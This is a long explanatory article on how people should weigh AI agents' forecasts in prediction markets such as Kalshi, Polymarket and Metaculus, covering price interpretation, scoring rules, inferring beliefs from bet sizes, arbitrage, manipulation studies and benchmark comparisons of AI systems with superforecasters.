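# Deferring to or disagreeing with AI agents in prediction markets: how people should and do combine their judgement with a machine's forecast

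## Prediction markets, AI agents and the choice a forecaster faces

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The simplest contract has two sides, YES and NO. YES pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and NO pays the reverse. Kalshi's *How prediction markets work*, an explainer from one of the largest exchanges, uses the example of whether the US government would shut down on 31 January 2026. YES cost 30 cents and NO cost 70, so a YES buyer stood to gain 70 cents or lose 30. The exchange matches traders with each other and charges fees, but doesn't take either side itself.

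Kalshi operates under a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Its main rival, Polymarket, runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Kalshi's trading volume for the year had passed 291 billion dollars by 23 October, according to The Block's *Phantom rolls out Kalshi prediction markets to US users* (2026). An essay in Asterisk (2026), by the head of an AI forecasting company, puts the sports share of that volume at roughly 90%. Several states call Kalshi's sports contracts illegal gambling, according to CBS News' *Kalshi plans to start offering stock and ETF trading in coming months*.

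Some traders in prediction markets are now AI agents. These programs use language models to research a question and estimate a probability, and they may trade on that estimate without a person approving each step. People can often see an agent's positions, its probability or its reasons, and then have to decide whether to revise their own forecasts.

### What a price means

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance expects a YES contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they buy at 60 cents and sell at 80. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which must be somewhere within the range of the traders' beliefs. The question is where in that range it falls.

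The economist Charles Manski pressed this question in 2004, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model. Their traders care about percentage gains and losses in wealth (in the jargon, they have logarithmic utility), so nobody bets everything on one contract. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price *π*, then buys this many YES contracts:

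*x* = *y* (*q* − *π*) / (*π* (1 − *π*))

A negative result means buying NO. If a trader has 1,000 dollars and believes the probability is 45% when the price is 60 cents, the formula gives −625, so the trader buys 625 NO contracts at 40 cents each, for 250 dollars. If everyone's purchases must sum to zero, with NO contracts counted as negative, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. For example, if one trader has 3,000 dollars and believes 70%, and another has 1,000 dollars and believes 30%, the price is 60 cents.

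In Manski's example, traders are indifferent to risk and stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. At 33 cents, a buyer's budget then covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so the market balances only if sellers outnumber buyers two to one, and the price is the 67th percentile of beliefs rather than the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that, with more ordinary attitudes to risk, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were moderately spread out. The gap grew as beliefs spread further, and it was widest for prices near 0 and 1 dollar.

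The average belief can still be wrong. For it to be correct, prices must be calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70 cents should happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other price. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depends heavily on the subject. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% of the time in weather. Whether very cheap contracts are overpriced is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, which suggests that people overpay for long shots. But when they gave every event equal weight, regardless of its number of contracts or the money spent on it, the same purchases gained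 about 4 cents per dollar. It is therefore reasonable to start by reading a price of 60 cents as roughly 60%, but not as exactly 60%.

### Stated probabilities, and how to score them

Metaculus is a forecasting platform that resembles a prediction market but has no trading. People enter a probability, and the site publishes the median of those forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the platform is not a market, since nobody buys shares or stakes money, and the rewards are leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes.

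The difference affects how much people can learn about what other forecasters think. On Metaculus, someone who thinks an event has a 45% chance enters 45%, and this counts as one forecast regardless of their wealth. In a market, the same belief shows up only as a purchase of NO or as no trade, and a trader's influence on the price is proportional to the money they stake.

A stated probability is also easy to grade, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Researchers average the score over many questions, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

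Why square the difference? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a more obvious rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true, and rejects it because it is not "proper". The trouble is that it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 80% expects 0.68 points from saying so and 0.80 from saying 100%. Under the Brier score that person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, so honesty pays. More generally, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average Brier score works out to

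*q* (1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for being wrong, which grows with the square of the error. An error of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025, and an error of 15 points adds 0.0225, nine times as much.

The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't, which calibration doesn't measure. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in YES. A forecaster who had given every contract a 38% chance would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.24, but the forecasts would not have shown which contracts were more likely to end in YES.

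### What an agent does

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest public description of a trading agent. The researchers gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and no human could override individual trades. Each agent began a new cycle every 15 to 45 minutes, when the software supplied current prices, each contract's settlement rules, the agent's holdings and its recent wins and losses. The agent could search the web and keep notes between cycles.

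The instructions then proposed that the program research the event and estimate the true probability. Next, it should check which conditions make each side of the contract win, because a program that gets this backwards buys the wrong side. It should then work out the expected profit per contract after fees, and go on only if that is positive. Finally, it should choose how many contracts to trade, review its existing holdings and place the order.

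Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if a city's new metro line opens to passengers by 30 June, and YES costs 60 cents. The agent finds a news report that the line has passed its safety inspection, and puts the probability of YES at 75%. The expected profit is then 15 cents per contract before fees. Zhang and colleagues capped each agent's spending in any one market at 15% of its account, so an agent with the full 10,000 dollars could spend 1,500 dollars on 2,500 YES contracts. To get out early on Kalshi, it would buy NO contracts, and the exchange would cancel each pair of YES and NO contracts and pay out 1 dollar.

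There is a complication. The same instructions offered the agents a second way to make money, which was to trade on price movements and leave before the event was decided. An agent doing that can hold YES without giving the event a high probability. (All six agents lost money on Kalshi, by whichever route.)

Many agents forecast without trading. Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers enter bots that output only a number. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most of the winning bots combine several forecasts of the same question, correct the result for past miscalibration and keep it from getting too close to 0 or 100%.

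### Four ways to meet an agent's view

The most public trace an agent leaves is its position, meaning which side it holds, how many contracts it has and what price it paid for them. Polymarket's records link each trade to an account, which the platform calls a wallet, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could follow 2.48 million wallets. They caution that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. The trading data also leave out some of the ways contracts enter or leave a wallet, so an outsider can reconstruct holdings only in part. Kalshi is more opaque. The trade data that Le used give the price, size, side and time of each trade, but not the account.

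A stated probability, like those of the Metaculus bots, removes the guesswork about the number. It says nothing about where the number came from.

Of these forms, only a written rationale lets a person check whether the agent has already taken a particular fact into account. The agents in *Prediction Arena* could attach their reasoning to each trade, and Metaculus encourages its forecasters to explain their forecasts in the comments. Many people also get something like a rationale without using a forecasting site, by asking a chatbot what is likely to happen. The *Asterisk* essayist thinks this already makes chatbots a primary source of forecasts, though mostly implicit ones.

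People can also let an agent trade with their own money. On 23 September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users' agents could trade Kalshi contracts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the user explains a strategy in ordinary language and the software turns it into fixed rules, which run as code once the user has reviewed and approved them. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades.

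People who use these agents are mostly trading on their own forecasts rather than deferring to an AI's. If the rule is "buy YES on the metro line whenever it drops below 50 cents", the user has made the forecast and the program carries it out. Public's launch text for its agents, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, stresses that an agent does only what the user tells it to do. But the user gives up the chance to reconsider. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, which covers the agents' trades in securities and cryptocurrency, the company sends no alert before an approved agent trades, and nobody can reverse a trade afterwards. The same document warns that the software's output may be inaccurate and tells users not to rely on it for investment decisions.

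Some users let an AI choose their trades outright, though the best record of this comes from cryptocurrency rather than prediction markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money in February and March 2026. The users supplied settings and a written strategy, and a language model picked the trades. Something similar may reach event contracts soon. According to Blockhead's *Robinhood's AI agent push sets up prediction market battle with Polymarket* (2026), Robinhood began letting customers open separate accounts for their AI agents in May 2026. The accounts started with stocks, and Robinhood plans to add event contracts later.

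### One case to keep in mind

In the metro line example, YES trades at 60 cents, so the market's probability is about 60%. An agent holds a large YES position. The reader, who lives near one of the stations and has followed the project for a while, puts the chance of opening by 30 June at 45%. What should the reader's estimate be after seeing the agent's position?

To defer is to adopt the agent's probability. With only a position to go on, there is no exact probability to adopt, just a guess that it lies somewhere above 60%. So suppose the agent also publishes its figure, 75%. Deferring then means going from 45% to 75%. Disagreeing means looking at the agent's forecast and staying at 45%. Deferring in part means moving some of the way, and psychologists measure how far with the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance that the person covers:

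final estimate = 45% + weight × (75% − 45%)

| Weight on the agent's forecast | Final estimate | Trade at 60 cents | Brier score if the line opens in time | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (disagree) | 45% | Buy NO | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One third | 55% | Buy NO, but less | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One half | 60% | None | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 (defer) | 75% | Buy YES | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Deferring to the agent is different from deferring to the market. Someone who defers to the market adopts its price of 60% as their forecast and has no reason to trade. The price also partly reflects the agent's opinion, because the agent's purchases helped set it.

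With these numbers, deferring fully to the AI is better on average than keeping one's own forecast exactly when the true chance is above 60%, the midpoint between 45% and 75%. The choice is difficult because the reader doesn't know the true chance.

On Metaculus the reader could enter any of the four estimates for free. In a market, small disagreements may not be worth acting on. At 55% the reader still thinks NO is underpriced by 5 cents. But the gap between the buying and selling price is often 2 to 5 cents, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a buyer typically loses half of it. Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet app that offers Kalshi's contracts, charges another 2 cents per contract, according to The Block. If the gap is 5 cents, the reader's expected profit after both costs is half a cent per contract.

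## What an agent's position reveals about its forecast

Suppose the agent in the metro example never publishes its 75%, and the reader can see only that it bought YES at 60 cents. If the agent means to hold the contract until it pays out, the purchase shows that it puts the probability of YES above 60%, because otherwise the contract would not be worth the price. A fee of 2 cents per contract raises that minimum to 62%. Buying NO at 40 cents plus the same fee would show that the agent puts the probability of YES below 58%.

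Whatever their attitude to risk, traders buy YES when their belief is above the price and NO when it is below, as Manski (2005) notes in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Their attitude to risk affects only how much they buy.

But the floor leaves a wide range of possible probabilities, including both 63% and 99%. If the reader at 45% moved halfway towards the agent, the new estimate would be 54% in the first case and 72% in the second. The floor also applies only to the time of purchase. An agent that bought at 45 cents in March has shown only that its probability was above 45% then, even if the price is 60 cents now.

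### What the size of the bet adds

Traders who are surer of themselves usually bet more, and the Kelly rule makes this exact. Someone who stakes a whole account on every favourable bet will almost certainly go broke in the end, while someone who makes tiny bets hardly grows the account at all. The Kelly rule picks the stake that makes the account grow fastest over many bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that a Kelly bettor behaves exactly like the trader with logarithmic utility from the previous section. With *q* for the trader's probability and *π* for the price, as before, the share of the account to spend on YES is

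*f* = (*q* − *π*) / (1 − *π*)

An agent at 75% facing a price of 60 cents would spend 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5% of its money. An observer can run the formula backwards:

*q* = *π* + *f* (1 − *π*)

If the agent has spent 10% of its money at 60 cents, its probability is 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 64%.

Many traders bet only a fixed part of the Kelly amount, because the full amount leads to large swings and their probabilities may be wrong. If the agent bets half the Kelly amount, the 10% it spent corresponds to a full Kelly bet of 20%, and its probability is 68%. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half is the same as moving halfway to the market price and then betting the full amount, and 64% is halfway between 68% and the market price of 60%. An observer therefore can't tell from the position alone whether the agent's research led to 64%, or led to 68% and the agent gave the market price equal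 weight.

Spending limits also make an agent's forecast harder to infer. Under the 15% cap in *Prediction Arena*, an agent that forecasts 75% and would otherwise spend 37.5% stops at 15%, and the formula returns 66%. Any other forecast above 66% gives the same result, so the observer again learns only a lower bound.

The bigger problem is that an observer rarely knows how much money the agent has. Suppose the observer sees that the agent holds $1,500 worth of YES shares, bought at 60 cents each.

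| Agent's total money | Share spent | Probability if it bets the full Kelly amount | Probability if it bets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 37.5% | 75% | 90% |
| $10,000 | 15% | 66% | 72% |
| $15,000 | 10% | 64% | 68% |
| $100,000 | 1.5% | 60.6% | 61.2% |

Looking up the agent's Polymarket wallet helps only if the owner has no other wallets, and Kalshi's data don't allow such a lookup. A language model may also choose its stakes by some other rule, or follow no rule at all.

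Comparing an agent's bets with each other partly solves this problem. If an agent spends six times as much in one 60-cent market as in another, and bets the same fraction of the Kelly amount in both, then its probability is six times as far above the price in the first market, however much money it has.

### Trades that carry no forecast

All of this assumes that the agent bought YES because its forecast was higher than the probability implied by the market price. It may instead have bought only to resell at a better price, or for one of many other reasons.

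Arbitrage means buying a set of contracts that pays more than it costs, however the event turns out. If YES costs 55 cents and NO costs 42, a trader can buy one of each for 97 cents and collect a dollar. The trader needs no opinion about the event, but an observer who noticed only the YES purchase would infer that the trader put its probability above 55%. Similarly, if exactly one of three candidates will win, one NO contract on each pays 2 dollars in total. Buying all three for 1.94 dollars earns 6 cents, but it looks like pessimism about every candidate.

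Some of the accounts on Polymarket that look most like machines hold arbitrage positions, which reveal nothing about the event because they guarantee a profit whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders made 39.6 million dollars from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. The researchers grouped each account's trades into windows of about an hour and looked for sets that guaranteed a profit. About 10.6 million dollars came from pairing YES and NO on the same contract. Most of the rest came from markets with several outcomes, including 17.3 million from buying NO across the outcomes. The top account made 2 million dollars in 4,049 transactions, and the researchers describe the biggest players as "bot-like".

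An hour is long enough, though, that someone who buys YES, reads bad news and buys NO forty minutes later may complete a pair without planning to. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applies a much stricter test to Polymarket events listed up to the end of 2025. It covers only markets with several linked outcomes, and for the main strategy it requires the trader to acquire every contract in the set within about ten seconds of cashing in on it. It reports 1.12 million dollars, compared with the roughly 29 million that Saguillo and colleagues found in markets of this kind. Much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions. The 40 million is a reasonable estimate of what accounts made from offsetting positions, but an unreliable one of what they made from deliberate arbitrage.

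Polymarket also lets traders convert some positions into others, which makes holdings harder to interpret. In a race between A, B and C, holding NO on A and NO on B pays 1 dollar if A or B wins and 2 dollars if C wins. That is the same as holding 1 dollar in cash and YES on C, and Polymarket will swap the first for the second on request. An account can therefore hold YES on C without having bought it.

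Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, say at 58 and 62 cents, and earn the difference. Their holdings depend on what other traders want to buy and sell, so a market maker may hold a lot of YES only because many pessimistic traders sold it.

Hedgers buy contracts as insurance. A café owner who will lose money if the metro line opens late might buy NO at 40 cents while believing the chance of a delay is only 35%. An agent that manages the owner's money might do the same. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, so traders have no reason to hedge.

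An old position can also mislead people about an agent's current forecast. Suppose an agent bought YES at 45 cents and now puts the probability at 59%, while buyers offer 58 cents and sellers ask 62. Selling would bring in 56 cents after a 2-cent fee, but the agent values the contract at 59 cents. It therefore keeps its YES position, even though its forecast has fallen below the market's 60%, the midpoint between the two prices.

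### Bets that move the price

Some people trade to change the price. Politicians, for instance, have bet on themselves, hoping to look more likely to win. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed hundreds of bets to test how long the effect on the price lasts.

They used Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency called Mana. At the time, 100 Mana cost 1 dollar, and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. An algorithm takes the other side of trades. It keeps a stock of YES and NO contracts, and in the standard case the price of YES is the NO stock divided by the total. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. If someone then spends 106 Mana on YES, the algorithm adds 106 contracts to both stocks and gives the buyer enough YES contracts to bring the product of the two stocks back to 1,000 × 1,000. That leaves 1,106 NO and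 about 904 YES, which raises the price to 55%. So it can cost about a dollar to move a Manifold price by 5 percentage points.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 points in one group, pushed it down by 5 points in another and left the last group alone. Since chance decided the direction, the bets contained no information about the events. Other traders should have undone them, but did so only slowly:

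| Time since the bet | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The researchers use their model to give two reasons why the prices didn't go back. The first is that traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop before they have fully corrected the price. In a simulation with 11 traders, the price recovered only about 40% of the shift. The second is that traders may treat the new price as information and revise their beliefs towards it. If they adopt it completely, the price never recovers.

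The differences between markets fit this account, although the statistical evidence for them is fairly weak. Markets with more traders recovered 33% of the shift in a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check a second estimate, recovered 47%, compared with 23% for the others.

A follow-up experiment used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The gap shrank there too but was still visible on each of the six days after the bets. The markets were small, and the average bet cost under 16 dollars. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. When Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the biggest prediction markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect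 that a shift of the same size would last even longer there, because it would cost more to undo and traders would be more likely to think that someone with information had caused it.

### Counting the agent twice

An agent's honest bets also move the price, so someone who consults both the price and the agent's forecast may count that forecast twice. Suppose the other traders in a thin market have 6,000 dollars between them and an average belief of 50%, so the price is 50 cents. An agent then arrives with 4,000 dollars and a probability of 75%. If everyone follows the Kelly rule, the new price is the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60 cents.

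Someone who visits this market afterwards finds a price of 60% and an agent with a large YES position. The agent's trading moved the price up from 50%, so a visitor who treated the position as a reason to go above 60% would be counting the same evidence twice.

Suppose the visitor knows the agent's forecast is 75% and wants to give the agent and the other traders equal weight. The other traders' forecast is 50%, so the equally weighted average is 62.5%. Averaging 75% with the current price of 60% instead gives 67.5%, which is 5 percentage points too high. The agent already accounts for 40% of the price, so this average gives it 70% of the weight and the other traders only 30%.

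The remedy is to start from the price before the agent traded. An outsider can often find that price on Polymarket but would have to guess it on Kalshi.

Ignoring the agent because its view is "already in the price" is the opposite mistake, since a small trade moves the price only slightly. With 100 dollars instead of 4,000, the agent would have raised the price only to 50.4 cents. The price would then leave out nearly all of the agent's view, and a visitor who trusted the agent would have good reason to forecast a probability above the price.

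These calculations rely on the Kelly rule. In Manski's all-or-nothing model, an agent that forecasts 61% and an equally rich agent that forecasts 99% buy the same number of contracts at 60 cents, so the price reflects which side the agent is on and how much money it has, but not how confident it is.

A price in this model also reveals little about what traders believe on average. At a price of 60 cents, traders with 60% of the money must believe that the chance is above 60%. If they all put it barely above 60% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average belief is about 36%. If they are all certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 60%, the average is about 84%. Any average in between is possible. Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it. So a price of 60 cents could come from traders with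 strong opinions of their own or from traders who have mostly adopted the price as their forecast.

Beliefs as lopsided as these are probably rare, and the gap is usually much smaller. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the price doesn't need to match the average belief as long as it predicts well. That is a fair answer for people who want a forecast, but it doesn't help them work out how much of the price comes from the agent.

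### When someone takes the other side

To buy NO at 40 cents, the metro reader needs someone to buy YES at 60. If that buyer is an agent that has researched the question, its willingness to trade is a reason for the reader to reconsider. Two theorems address the extreme version of this idea.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the agreement theorem, which gives conditions under which two people must assign the same probability to an event. The theorem assumes that they have the same prior, meaning that they would give the same probability if they had the same information, and that each updates correctly after learning something different. It also assumes that their new probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

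Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased to any degree. Two people each see one toss. The person who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the person who saw tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. This is harder if each may have seen several tosses, because three heads and one tail also lead to 2/3, so the number no longer shows how much evidence is behind it. The two people will still agree eventually, but they may have to exchange revised numbers several times. An agent's forecast of 75% is similarly unclear, because it could rest on one news report or on fifty.

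Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is picked at random, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1. Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They can go on disagreeing because Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know his probability. If Bob announces 1/3 and Ann still answers 1/2, he can rule out 3, because she would have answered 0 if the number were 3. He then moves to 1/2 as well. Someone who only watches an agent's position has no such exchange with it.

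In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied similar reasoning to markets and proved that rational traders who dislike risk won't trade if private information is their only reason to. Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about refusing to join any club that would have him.

In one example, a buyer can bet 1 dollar on YES against a seller at even odds. The chance of YES depends on a clue with five possible values, and its actual value is 3. The buyer knows only that the clue is 3 or 4, and so puts the chance of YES at 2/3. The seller knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so puts the chance of NO at 2/3. If they think no further, both accept the bet.

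Now suppose that the buyer and seller reason about each other. If the clue were 1, the seller would know it, see that YES was 80% likely and refuse. So a buyer who knows that the clue is 1 or 2, and sees that the seller is willing, can conclude that it is 2. NO is then 75% likely, so the buyer should refuse. By the same reasoning, with the roles reversed, a seller who knows that the clue is 4 or 5 should refuse. Both therefore accept only when the clue is 3, and YES is then exactly 50% likely. The bet is worth nothing to either of them, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

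People do trade, of course, so at least one of the theorem's premises must fail in real markets. In fact all of them can:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason to trade except private information | Hedgers want insurance |
| Traders agree on what a piece of new information means, even if they began with different beliefs about the event | A person and a language model may interpret the same inspection report differently |
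| Traders don't enjoy risk | Some people bet for fun |
| It is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable | Traders may not think through what the other side's acceptance implies |

The last premise is especially demanding. In the example, a buyer who thinks only one step ahead notices that the seller would accept the bet whether the clue was 3 or 4. The seller's acceptance then seems to give the buyer no new information, so the buyer goes ahead.

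Milgrom and Stokey also proved that once prices have adjusted, traders can ignore their private information, because the price change already reflects everything useful in it. If so, everyone should defer to the market, but then it is hard to see why anyone would gather information or how it would get into the price. Milgrom and Stokey admit that their theorem leaves these questions open.

How much evidence a trade gives the metro reader depends on who is on the other side. An algorithm like Manifold's trades with anybody, so its willingness to sell NO is no evidence. A person who bets for fun gives very little, and an agent that bought YES because of its own forecast gives more if its forecasts are good. But if the reader has seen that the station still has no tracks, and the agent has only read the news, the agent should be the one to reconsider.

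## How accurate AI agents are against market prices and skilled people

To weigh the agent's bet, the metro reader needs to know how accurate agents have been, and compared with what. Researchers compare them with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), teams of expert forecasters, and the market price. As of late 2026, the best agents are roughly as accurate as the superforecasters and expert teams. Most agents are less accurate than the market price, and it is still uncertain whether any of them reliably beats it.

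### Superforecasters

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up. According to its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from the developer Cassi AI. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

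"Caught up" means that the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about 41% of the time. A p-value such as 0.14 doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a real gap measured on too few questions could also produce it.

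Half of ForecastBench's questions, the dataset questions, come from templates filled with published data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the market questions, come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a preliminary table covering only those questions placed 17 entries above the superforecasters. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, whereas the dataset questions involve looking up data and working out base rates, which suits language models particularly well. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, the first AI system to do so.

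The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that the adjusted score for market questions is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative score means the forecaster beat the price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the price scored 0.100, a difference of −0.017. Cassi's system got −0.022, which puts it 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters, though it answered none of the same questions.

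This comparison assumes that the market price was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because agents now trade on them, the adjustment understates Cassi's skill. It could also overstate that skill if the newer questions come from less active markets.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the institute had compared improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks some of the "market questions" are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

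Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is good. ForecastBench compares AI systems that are allowed to combine many forecasts and search without limit with people who had one attempt. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

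Scores published on different dates also need to be compared with care. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Both superforecaster scores were based on the same forecasts from 2024. Dominus found that the index had fallen because ForecastBench recalculates it as new questions resolve, and the newer questions were harder.

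### Teams of experts

Metaculus' bot tournaments avoid the problem of old forecasts. Each season, a team of the site's Pro Forecasters and many bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts into one, using the median for yes/no questions. It combined the Pros' forecasts the same way.

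The two teams then get a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question, this is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could easily be luck. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41.

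| Type of question | Bot team's score, second quarter of 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.47 |
| All | −20.03 | −1.25 |

The yes/no row is the most relevant to prediction markets. If the Pro team gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, a bot team scoring −14.8 would have given it about 60%, and one scoring −2.51 about 68%. The other rows are based on very little data. Only nine of the spring questions were multiple choice and 21 were numerical, so the bots' lead on numerical questions may not last.

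The bot team's improvement came suddenly. Its scores in the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025 were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03, with no overall improvement. The newest results suggest that spring 2026 wasn't a fluke. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 (p = 0.935), which is close to a draw.

Most people in a market see one agent, though, rather than a team of ten bots. Nine of the ten Pros individually finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but in spring the best single bot also did worse against the Pro team than teams of bots did. It scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

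Adding still more bots lowered team scores. In spring, scores fell as teams grew beyond ten members and levelled off at around fifty members. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to weaker forecasters joining as a team grows. The number of agents on one side of a market is therefore a poor guide to whether that side is right, even if they don't all make the same mistakes.

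Metaculus notes that the Pros use language models too, so the tournament partly compares agents working alone with experts who have AI help.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. A bot won it for the first time in September 2026, and others took second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about 2,000 dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is a less strict test than the match against the Pros. Entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and the scoring favours whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps a program that can update all its forecasts every day. The questions also resolve within four months, so the Cup doesn't test forecasts that look years ahead.

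### The market price

A trader has to beat the market price to make money, and a forecaster who can't beat it might as well copy it. Dominus used ForecastBench's data up to 11 August 2026 to compare 527 entries with the price, each on at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did worse than the price by more than chance would easily explain, and none did demonstrably better.

Whether any forecaster demonstrably beat the market price depends on how we adjust for the number of tests. If 527 forecasters had no advantage over the price, about 13 would still look significantly better at the usual threshold by luck. Among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the price, we would expect luck to produce about two apparent winners, and there were two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Taken alone, their p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 look strong.

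Dominus argues that it is fair to look at these two without the adjustment, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for topping the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions. The top entry among several hundred has usually had some luck as well as skill.

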